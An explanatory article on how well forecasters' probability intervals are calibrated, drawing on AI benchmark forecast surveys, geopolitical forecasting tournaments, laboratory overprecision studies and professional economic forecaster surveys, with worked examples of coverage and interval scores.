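# Calibration of forecasters' probability intervals on AI benchmark progress

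## Probability intervals and how their calibration is measured

A probability interval is a range of values with a forecaster's stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Economists publish such intervals for inflation and growth, entrants in forecasting tournaments give them for quantities in world politics, and since 2021 forecasters have also given them for the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on standard tests. The stated probability matters as much as the range, because people use both to plan. If someone's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, people who rely on them will see outcomes fall outside the range two and a half times as often as they expected.

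In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked its readers, "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?" *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes Cybench as a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. Respondents learned that the best AI system so far had solved 35% of them, and they could add an 80% interval to their answer. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the median answer was 62% and the best score turned out to be 82%. For the arithmetic below, suppose that one respondent answered 62% with an 80% interval from 50% to 75%.

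### What a "best score by a date" is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. The "best score by a date" is the highest result reported for any eligible system by that date. This score cannot fall if the rules stay the same, so the starting score is the lowest possible outcome, and on most benchmarks 100% is the highest.

The rules determine which results count. Those for Cybench appear in a Manifold prediction market that matched the survey question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* A system could make up to ten attempts at a task if the computing cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same work, and the organisers could adjust or reject scores if the tasks had leaked into a system's training data. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems also in the survey, Binksmith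 and colleagues accepted only single attempts, so they did not count a reported 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model, which they understood to be the best of five attempts.

Some platforms ask forecasters for probabilities over ranges of scores instead of a median and an interval. One example is Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which is about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions. The question specifies who keeps the score, and the day and approximate hour at which it counts. In February 2026 the site's combined forecast was 34% for a score from 50 to 55, 45% for 55 to 65 and 21% for 65 to 75. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives a median of about 59 and an 80% interval of roughly 51 to 70, so the two formats provide much the same information.

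### Calibration and sharpness

A percentile forecast is the value below which the forecaster puts a stated share of the probability. The median is the 50th percentile. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the imagined Cybench respondent gave a 10% chance to a score below 50 and a 10% chance to a score above 75. Statisticians call an interval with equal tails like this a central interval. The outcome of 82 fell above the interval, but one miss doesn't show that the respondent was poorly calibrated, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five.

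Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals have coverage near 80%. Judging this requires many intervals. Much lower coverage is the usual sign of overprecision, the habit of giving intervals that are too narrow for their stated probability. Laboratory studies of judgement have repeatedly found overprecision.

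Probability intervals can be calibrated and still be useless. Suppose a forecaster giving 80% intervals answers four out of five benchmark questions with "0% to 100%" and the fifth with a narrow range where the score has no chance of landing. Coverage will be exactly 80%, but the forecaster lacks sharpness, meaning narrow intervals. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. The aim is to be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated, and later work has largely kept this formulation.

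Their simulation shows a less contrived version of the same problem. In each of 10,000 trials, it drew a "state of the weather" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw the state each time and forecast from it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so coverage did not distinguish them. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster's, because they did not use the available information about the state.

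### The interval score

A single number can reward both properties. For a central interval from *l* to *u* with stated probability 1 − α, the interval score is

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

and the second term is zero when the interval contains the outcome. In this form, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for disease forecasts, lower is better. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each point of miss costs 10. The Cybench interval of 50 to 75 is 25 wide and missed 82 by 7, which gives 25 + 10 × 7 = 95. A more cautious respondent who said 40 to 90 would have scored 50.

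The wide interval does not always score better, though. Had the best score been 70, the narrow interval would have scored 25, which is better than the wide one's score, still 50. The narrow interval scores better whenever the outcome falls inside it or misses it by less than 2.5 points, which means anywhere between 47.5 and 77.5.

The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". For an 80% interval, the factor is 10. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 10 if the outcome lies above the new end. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds one in ten, so the best upper end is the forecaster's own 90th percentile. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 10th. The factor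 is 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval.

Bracher and colleagues also give a case in which coverage and score rank two models differently. Two statistical models made one-week-ahead forecasts of flu-like illness in the 2016/17 American season, with 80% intervals of similar width. One model's intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the other's covered all of them. The first model looks better calibrated because its coverage was closer to 80%, but it scored worse because it was penalized for its misses and didn't have narrower intervals to offset the penalties.

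The score is in the units of the outcome, so a few volatile questions can dominate an average taken over questions with different scales or very different forecast lengths (the time from making a forecast to the date that fixes its outcome). For this reason, Bracher and colleagues advise looking at forecast lengths separately.

Coverage and the interval score use only two points of a forecast. When a forecaster supplies a full distribution, one can also find the percentile at which each outcome fell. If the forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so a bar chart of the percentiles is flat. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a U shape, with too many outcomes at both extremes, suggests that the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope from one side to the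 other points to bias. Counting only hits and misses can hide bias because it does not distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it. A flat chart, however, does not guarantee good forecasts. In an example that Gneiting and colleagues take from the meteorologist Hamill, every forecast is too high, too low or too spread out, but the errors cancel and the chart is almost flat.

### Whose coverage?

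Reports of forecasting results use "coverage" for largely unrelated quantities. Calibration is defined in terms of one person's coverage over many questions. If someone gives a hundred 80% intervals and 78 of them contain the true value, that record is some evidence of how reliable their next interval will be.

Surveys more often report the share of respondents whose intervals contained a single outcome. Epoch AI reports that 70.0% of the 130 valid 80% intervals for Cybench contained the final score. All 130 intervals were checked against the same score, so the 70.0% describes where that score fell relative to the spread of forecasts, not how well calibrated the respondents were. If all 130 had given the same interval, the share would have been either 0% or 100%, and neither figure would have shown whether their probabilities were well calibrated.

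Such data can still expose overprecision, sometimes before the outcomes are known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. One question concerned the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) pointed out that the answers disagreed so much that at most half could be right whatever the outcome. One such question might be a fluke, but Carlini found the overconfidence across all the questions. If at most half of a group can be right on question after question, its members cannot all have 90% coverage.

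The coverage of a crowd's combined distribution can differ from that of its members' distributions. The common method is to average the individual distributions, and averaging widens them. Suppose one forecaster's 80% interval is 40 to 50 and another's is 70 to 80, both with bell-shaped distributions. The average has two humps and an 80% interval of about 42 to 78, far wider than either person's. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that this tendency is general, and they cite a proof by Hora that any nontrivial mixture of two calibrated density forecasts is itself uncalibrated. The extra width helps when the individuals are overprecise, which may be why averaging does so well in practice, but it hurts when they are not. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if each person's stated uncertainty matches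 their typical error, the average is underconfident by an amount that grows with their disagreement.

Averaging the matching percentiles of the same two forecasts instead would give an interval of 55 to 65. Under the conditions of that paper, this method is also underconfident, but less so. In the example, neither forecaster thought the resulting range likely. So a crowd's good coverage does not show that its members are calibrated, and it depends partly on the method used to combine their forecasts.

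### How little a few outcomes prove

Benchmark surveys tend to have only a handful of questions, which provide little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five 80% intervals all contain the outcome is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That result is therefore not surprising, and it is not a sign that the intervals were too wide. The table compares this forecaster with two overprecise ones, whose "80%" intervals contain the outcome 60% and 50% of the time.

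| Result | True coverage 80% | True coverage 60% | True coverage 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five of five succeed | 33% | 8% | 3% |
| At least four of five succeed | 74% | 34% | 19% |
| Five or fewer of ten succeed | 3% | 37% | 62% |

Four or more successes out of five are weak evidence of calibration, because they are only about twice as likely from the calibrated forecaster as from the one whose intervals succeed 60% of the time. Failures can be stronger evidence. A calibrated forecaster gets five or fewer successes out of ten only about 3% of the time, so such a record is a good reason to suspect poor calibration. Measuring coverage precisely takes many intervals. Even with 100 independent intervals, a calibrated forecaster's coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from chance alone.

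All of this assumes that outcomes are independent, but benchmark outcomes are correlated. A new model that is unexpectedly better at nearly everything raises the record on many tests at once, which can push several outcomes outside their intervals together. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey move together, perhaps because they reflect a shared underlying capability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a positive rank correlation between every pair of twelve benchmarks across 96 configurations of recent AI models. The correlations averaged 0.79, and the leading common factor rose with release date. Forecast errors could be less correlated than scores, since a forecaster may already have allowed for the common rise, but an unexpected jump in general capability would still affect most of the forecasts at once.

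When outcomes are positively correlated, a set of intervals carries less information about coverage than the same number of independent ones. In the extreme case, five 80% intervals either all contain their outcomes or all miss, so a calibrated forecaster gets all five right 80% of the time and none right 20% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, all five would miss about three times in ten thousand. For cases in between, a standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent intervals by dividing the number of intervals, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one interval's success and another's. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, five intervals are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more benchmarks with the same deadline could never raise that number above two.

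## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Tournaments on world politics have produced a large number of outcomes, which benchmark surveys lack. The best known ran from 2011 to 2015 with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on the same questions. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project eventually had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions.

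*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on calibration. It analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's forecasters made on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters were not representative of the public. Their median age was 35, 83% were men and 26% had doctorates. Those who made at least 25 forecasts earned $150 to $250 a year, and most of the forecasters spent several hours a week forecasting.

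IARPA wrote the questions and tried to leave out easy ones, meaning events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. About two-thirds (227) had two possible outcomes, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Another 45 had several, such as who would win Taiwan's 2012 presidential election. The other 72 were conditional. Forecasters gave one probability if another event happened first and a second if it did not, and only the forecast whose condition was met counted. Questions stayed open for 1 to 549 days, 114 on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked.

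The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability of each outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't, while an even split scores 0.5 either way. Like the interval score, the Brier score is proper. A leaderboard showed forecasters' running averages and updated whenever a question closed.

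### Confidence and accuracy

Moore and colleagues measured a forecaster's confidence as the highest probability the forecaster gave to any outcome, then checked how often that outcome occurred. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3). An earlier review of overconfidence research had found an average gap of 9 points.

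This result is less precise than the half a million forecasts suggest, because thousands of people answered the same 344 questions, and one surprising election made many forecasts wrong together. If all forecasters had been right or wrong together on each question, chance alone would have given the share of correct forecasts a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. A true gap of zero would therefore fit the data about as well as a gap of 2 points, but a gap of 9 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

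Confidence matched accuracy at most levels, but not near certainty. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Very confident forecasts did worst when made soon after a question opened. Errors near certainty matter more for probability intervals than the average gap between confidence and accuracy does, because the ends of an interval are also claims about unlikely outcomes.

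As a question's closing date approached, forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose together, and they remained slightly overconfident throughout. Some of this rise requires little skill, because an event that must happen by 1 March usually becomes less likely with each day that passes without it. However, these forecasters did not gain confidence faster than accuracy, as people in some earlier experiments did when they received more information.

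The project also ran an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take an hour of training or none. The training encouraged them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where appropriate. It also warned them about overconfidence and gave them a practice test with feedback.

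| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mostly by lowering forecasters' confidence, while teamwork helped mostly by raising their accuracy. Teamwork alone did not reduce overconfidence by a statistically significant amount. The benefit of training lasted through the forecasting year, which surprised Moore and colleagues because the effect had faded in earlier studies of training.

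The researchers suspect that regular feedback mattered too, but the experiment could not test its effect because everyone received feedback. People with three years' experience were also no better calibrated than people with one. Even the untrained forecasters working alone did better than earlier research would suggest, and it is unclear why.

These figures are averages over large groups. The standard deviation of overconfidence between forecasters was 7 to 13 points, depending on the condition. With an average of only 65 questions per forecaster, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points, so it is hard to say how many forecasters were poorly calibrated. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise did little to identify the well-calibrated ones.

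### Superforecasters and forecast length

Each year the project put its top performers, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their results did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years, although one would expect this because people chosen for a good record have usually had some luck. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), about 1.5% of 14,300 participants over more than a decade became superforecasters. The combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters (lower is better).

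That record shows accuracy, which depends only partly on calibration. Forecasters also improve their Brier scores by separating events that will happen from events that won't. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues say the project won because it was faster than its rivals at finding ways to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 in the right direction. Moore and colleagues excluded superforecasters from their data, so the 2-point gap does not describe them.

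The tournament provides little evidence about long-range forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away. AI Digest's survey asked about scores up to a year ahead, at the far end of that range. The published curves also don't show accuracy by number of days, because Moore and colleagues measured time as a share of each question's duration. The halfway point could be a few days or nine months before a question's closing date.

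Tetlock's earlier survey of political experts, which included longer forecasts, found that their overconfidence averaged 12 points. It exceeded 20 points for long-term forecasts in the experts' own field and was about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. Forecast length may account for much of that difference, but expertise differed as well. Tetlock's experts also had no training in probability and no prompt feedback, so their results can't be compared cleanly with the tournament's.

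### Judging a probability and choosing a range

Tournament forecasters put probabilities on outcomes that IARPA had listed, whereas someone giving an 80% interval has to choose its endpoints. In laboratory experiments, people give noticeably different answers to the two kinds of question, even though both should in principle express the same beliefs. Their ranges are much less well calibrated than their probabilities.

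Some of the earliest calibration figures come from students, most of them at Harvard Business School, in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013, first circulated in 1969). The students gave percentiles for quantities they did not know. In two of the groups, their 50% ranges contained only 33% of the true values and their 98% ranges only 61%. After the researchers showed the students their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values, the shares rose to 44% and 77% on ten new quantities.

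Later experiments mostly had similar results. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, write that 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time. They add that changing the wording of the question alters how overprecise people are but does not make them underprecise. They also point out that a question with two possible answers cannot isolate overprecision. Someone who is too sure of "yes" is both overrating their own performance and claiming too much precision, so the small gap in the tournament does not measure how wide the same forecasters' ranges would have been.

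Past data do not necessarily improve calibration. In a 1973 study, Brown asked 31 people for percentiles of 14 quantities, including the American consumer price index, and gave them long historical series for each one. Their 98% ranges still missed 42% of the outcomes. On 11 of the questions, they would have had no misses if they had given the lowest and highest values in the series. The other three series had risen or fallen steadily, and any simple continuation of the trend would have come close.

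Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, compared the two kinds of question. Twenty students gave 50%, 75% and 100% probability ranges for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188. Another twenty saw those ranges and judged how likely each was to contain the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and the students who had produced the ranges were significantly more overconfident. When the judges then produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

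In two experiments, *Subjective probability intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found that overconfidence almost vanished when people judged the probability of ranges they were given instead of producing their own. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave a range.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges about both the industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one of the subjects. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the true values, which should have made the ranges contain those values more often, but they were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally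 overconfident. An AI researcher may therefore have a better central guess about a benchmark than an outsider but give an 80% interval that is no more reliable.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

Hansson and colleagues offer an explanation that relies on small samples and assumes no bias in how people think. Suppose someone who wants to estimate Burma's population recalls four other Asian countries and treats them as typical of the continent. If someone else supplies a range, the share of the four countries whose populations fall inside it is, on average, about right as an estimate of the probability that Burma's does. But if the person builds a range from the four, it is likely to be too narrow, because a few cases seldom include the extremes. The range may also be too high or too low, because the four countries can all happen to be large or small.

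The size of the error follows from the statistics of small samples. If values are normally distributed, a 50% range taken straight from four cases contains only 39% of the population even if its centre is right. Allowing for errors in the centre reduces this to 34%. In a simulation with real population figures, ranges based on three remembered countries supposedly had a 100% chance of containing the answer but did so only half the time. Forecasters who base a benchmark range on the few earlier benchmarks they remember would also make it too narrow.

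Soll, Palley and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. The people in their experiments knew roughly how much real quantities vary. They also knew that they were unsure where the distribution lay, but they did not know how to include that uncertainty and so did not widen their own distributions to allow for it. A benchmark forecaster making the same mistake would allow for the usual scatter around a trend but treat the trend itself as known.

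A more charitable explanation is that people give narrow ranges because they prefer an informative answer to a safe one. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that it often makes sense to give up some accuracy for usefulness. That may well describe ordinary conversation, but one reader objected that the experimenter specifically asks for a 90% range, so someone who understands the request has no reason to give a 50% one. The explanation might excuse the people giving the ranges, but the ranges are still too narrow for anyone who plans around them.

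Asking for intervals differently can improve their calibration somewhat. When people estimate the low and high ends separately, they give wider ranges. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* cites an experiment in which this raised the coverage of 80% intervals from 39% to 57%. In another method, experts first choose realistic low and high values, then say how confident they are that the range contains the answer. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which coverage for 80% intervals was 68.1%, a shortfall of 11.9 points with a margin of error of more than 8 points either way.

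### Tournament questions with ordered bins

Some tournament questions came closer to asking for a range. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) gives an example from the Good Judgment Project in which forecasters divided their probability between periods, such as "by 15 October 2011" and "between 16 October and 1 January". A later US-funded tournament used many more questions of this type. According to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), 154 of the tournament's 398 questions had outcomes with a natural order, with at most five options each. The tournament's questions lasted 87 days on average, and none lasted more than eight months.

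One can turn such answers into intervals, as with Good Judgment Open's question on Humanity's Last Exam. But published analyses of these tournaments focus on accuracy scores, and there is almost no evidence on how often the outcome fell within ranges that forecasters chose themselves.

Even if intervals derived from bins had good coverage, that would not show how well the same people choose their own ranges. The organisers' bins show forecasters which values someone considers plausible, and forecasters must assign a probability to every bin, including those they would otherwise have ignored. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran tested a method of this kind, with bins that span every possible value, and found that it reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. Having to give every listed outcome a probability may also explain some of the tournaments' good calibration. Moore and colleagues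 required forecasters to do this and cite it as a way to improve calibration.

People can also choose well-calibrated ranges themselves under favourable conditions. In two experiments in the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked weather forecasters for 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature. The ranges contained the actual temperature 73% of the time in one experiment (132 ranges) and 79% of the time in the other (432 ranges). These forecasters predicted the high temperature every working day and always learned the result soon afterwards. Participants in a study by Staël von Holstein forecast temperatures up to five days ahead, as well as rainfall, and did much worse. The middle 50% of their distributions contained 27% of the outcomes.

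Unlike weather forecasters, benchmark forecasters may give only five or ten ranges a year and wait until December to learn the results. A strong tournament record is good evidence that their probabilities are reliable for specific events over a few months, such as a 30% chance that a model will pass a given score by the summer. It is weaker evidence that their 80% intervals are reliable, because skill with probabilities does not necessarily carry over to a new kind of question. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the benefits of training extended modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

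The experiments suggest an easy check. A forecaster who gave 50 to 75 as an 80% interval for Cybench can return to it later, treat it as someone else's, and estimate the chance that the score will fall inside. If the estimate is only 60%, the interval is too narrow.

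## Surveys of professional economic forecasters

Professional economists share some of the advantages that helped those weather forecasters. They forecast the same few quantities every quarter, often for years, and they find out how they did. They have also long assigned probabilities to ranges of values, which tournament forecasters were asked to do only occasionally.

The longest record comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Chinn (2026) reports in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* that the latest panel expected continued growth and saw a low probability of a contraction.

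### From bins to a distribution

Panel members give a best guess for each variable. For a few, including inflation and real output growth, they also give probabilities. The Philadelphia Fed divides the possible values into ranges, or bins, and each economist spreads 100% across them, once for the current year and once for the next. In May 2024, the panel gave an average probability of 40% to core inflation of 2.5% to 2.9% that year, according to *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by the economist Marco Del Negro on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

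Researchers have to infer an 80% interval from the probabilities that economists assign to ranges of outcomes. Suppose an economist assigns a 20% probability to inflation between 1% and 2%, 60% to 2–3% and 20% to 3–4%. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives an 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) of 1.5% to 3.5%. Fitting a bell-shaped (normal) curve to the same answer concentrates more probability in the middle and gives an interval of about 1.7% to 3.3%, which is about a quarter narrower.

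When economists use only one or two bins, researchers have to assume even more about the shape of the distribution. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, fits a triangular distribution to such answers and a normal one to the rest. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, in *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, use a method that depends less on an assumed shape. According to Del Negro's post, the choice of method makes a big difference, especially for forecasts made long in advance.

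### How often the likeliest bin was right

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, who also worked on the tournament study, examined 16,559 forecasts from the survey in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% confident but correct 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Tournament forecasters who claimed certainty were right 84% of the time. Campbell and Moore split the data into exploration and validation halves and gave priority to results that held in both, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

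An economist's confidence here is the probability they gave to the bin they thought most likely, and they are correct if the outcome landed in that bin. The tournament study used nearly the same measure and found a gap of about 2 points between confidence and accuracy. The economists' 30-point gap is a failure of calibration, because a calibrated panel's most likely bins would have contained the outcome about 53% of the time, however wide the bins were.

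But the 23% measures how often the outcome fell in the bin an economist considered likeliest, not the coverage of the economists' probability intervals. The Philadelphia Fed chooses the bins, and an outcome just outside the likeliest one counts as wrong even if the economist gave the next bin a substantial probability. Suppose an economist always gives 53% to one bin and 20% to each of its neighbours. If 23% of outcomes land in the middle bin and 35% in each neighbour, the three bins together contain 93% of outcomes, which matches the total probability the economist gave them.

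That would be an odd pattern of errors, though. If the errors instead follow a bell curve centred on the most likely bin, a drop from 53% to 23% means they were about two and a half times as large as the economists' distributions implied. The economists' 80% intervals would then have covered about 40% of outcomes. This estimate is rough because it assumes every forecast was equally confident and perfectly centred.

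More experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues found the same problem in the ranges that experts gave.

The 16,559 forecasts also include some made in the last weeks of the year being forecast and others made almost two years before it ended, and these two groups have nearly opposite faults.

### Too confident early, too cautious late

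Del Negro and his co-authors studied individual forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. The panel forecasts each year's figure eight times, once a quarter from the start of the previous year to the end of the year itself. For each forecast length, the researchers divided the squared errors by the variance of the economists' own probability distributions. This ratio averages one if the stated uncertainty matches the errors.

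For forecasts made between one and two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four for both variables. For horizons shorter than four quarters, it was below one, so the economists were more accurate than they thought. The table shows the coverage that various ratios imply if errors are normally distributed around the forecast.

| Squared error ÷ stated variance | Typical error relative to stated | Coverage of 80% intervals |
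|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | 93% |
| 1 | equal | 80% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 64% |
| 4 | 2 times | 48% |

A few very large errors would break this link. If the ratio were 0.5 in nine years and 25 in a tenth, during a crash, the average would be almost 3. That looks like serious overprecision, yet nine of the ten 80% intervals would contain the outcome.

The estimates are also imprecise, because forty years of data provide only about forty outcomes per variable, no matter how many economists respond. For output growth, the ratio was significantly above one only for forecasts made seven or eight quarters ahead. For inflation, the 90% error bars included a ratio of one at every forecast horizon.

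Clements had found a similar pattern in 28 annual figures from 1983 to 2010. More than a year ahead, the economists understated their uncertainty about output growth, while their stated uncertainty about inflation was more accurate. By the fourth quarter of the year, they overstated their uncertainty about both. An interval of about half a percentage point either side of the central forecast would have contained annual growth 95% of the time, but their distributions implied a full point either side. For inflation, their stated uncertainty was roughly two and a half times too large.

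By November, most of the annual figure already exists. Annual growth compares average output over one year with average output over the year before, so growth early in the year counts for more than growth late in the year. A rise in the first quarter lifts all four quarters and has full weight, while a rise in the fourth lifts only one and has a quarter of the weight. Clements works out how much uncertainty should remain if growth in one quarter tells us nothing about growth in the next. His formula gives these values for the standard deviation, relative to a forecast made eight quarters ahead:

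| Quarters ahead | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 56% | 34% | 15% |

The economists' probability distributions narrowed much less than their forecast errors did. The economists seem not to have fully accounted for how much of the outcome they already knew.

A system released on 20 December can raise a benchmark's best score for the year as much as one released in March, because the score is not averaged over the year. AI Digest's survey asked about scores up to a year ahead. Economic forecasters shift from overconfidence to underconfidence at roughly that horizon, but there is no reason to expect benchmark forecasters to shift at the same point, or at all.

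Some earlier findings differ for the last few months. Clements cites two studies in which Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind measured coverage directly. For inflation forecasts made about a year ahead between 1969 and 2001, coverage was markedly below the stated probability at all three levels they tested. For output growth between 1982 and 2003, they again found overconfidence, at about the same level in all four quarters of the year.

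Differences between economists could explain part of the conflict. Suppose actual errors have a standard deviation of 1, and half the panel states 0.5 while the other half states 2. The average of 1.25 is too large, so the panel looks too cautious. Yet only about 73% of its 80% intervals contain the outcome, because the overconfident half's intervals contain it 48% of the time and the other half's nearly always do. Clements averages standard deviations in this way, and economists' standard deviations do differ by about this much. In Del Negro's data on output growth, some stay below 1 for most of the period while others are often above 2. But Del Negro's ratio uses the economists' own variances and still falls below one close to the date, so these differences don't fully resolve the conflict.

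### Can economists foresee uncertain times?

Even if intervals are too narrow on average, they could still be informative, because a user could widen them all by the same factor and learn from the differences in width between economists. In a second Liberty Street Economics post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro tests whether economists who state more uncertainty later make larger errors.

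He relates the logarithm of the error's size to the logarithm of the stated standard deviation. If the coefficient is one, economists whose stated uncertainty is 50% higher make errors that are 50% larger, while if it is zero, their errors are no larger.

For output growth more than five quarters ahead, the coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For inflation at longer horizons, it was between 0.2 and 0.5, so 50% more stated uncertainty went with errors only about 8% to 22% larger. At three quarters or less, both coefficients were consistent with one.

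Del Negro compared economists answering at the same time and found that those who expressed more certainty about long-range output growth were no more accurate. He also followed the same economists over time and found that their errors were no larger when their long-range distributions were wider. They recognised turbulent periods once these had begun, but did not anticipate them more than a year ahead.

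During the pandemic, forecasters' average stated uncertainty about the next year's output growth doubled in 2020. But their stated uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most panel members raised their inflation forecasts sharply and their errors became much larger.

### The European survey and the finance chiefs

The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, covering inflation, output growth and unemployment in the euro area. Its panel is fairly stable, and most members combine models with judgement. Clements cites a 2012 study by Kenny, Kostka and Masera that suggests the forecasters were overconfident about growth and inflation one and two years ahead. This agrees with the American results for the same forecast lengths, but the evidence is not wholly independent because the two economies share many of their largest shocks.

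Unlike those two surveys of economists, Duke University's quarterly survey of US finance chiefs lets respondents choose the ends of their ranges, in this case for the return on the S&P 500 share index over the coming year. McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs* explains that respondents give their 10th percentile as a worst case and their 90th as a best case, which makes an 80% interval.

Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts from ten years of surveys, according to Carrier Management (2013). In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), they reported that the 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, their spread was about 2.7 times what the intervals implied.

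This is the closest economic parallel to the Cybench question. Respondents gave their own 10th and 90th percentiles for a number about a year away, and most were not specialists in forecasting it. However, the 13,300 forecasts cover only about 40 outcomes, and those outcomes overlap. The year starting in March shares nine months with the year starting in June, for example, so the decade of data contains only about ten separate annual returns, including one from the 2008 crash.

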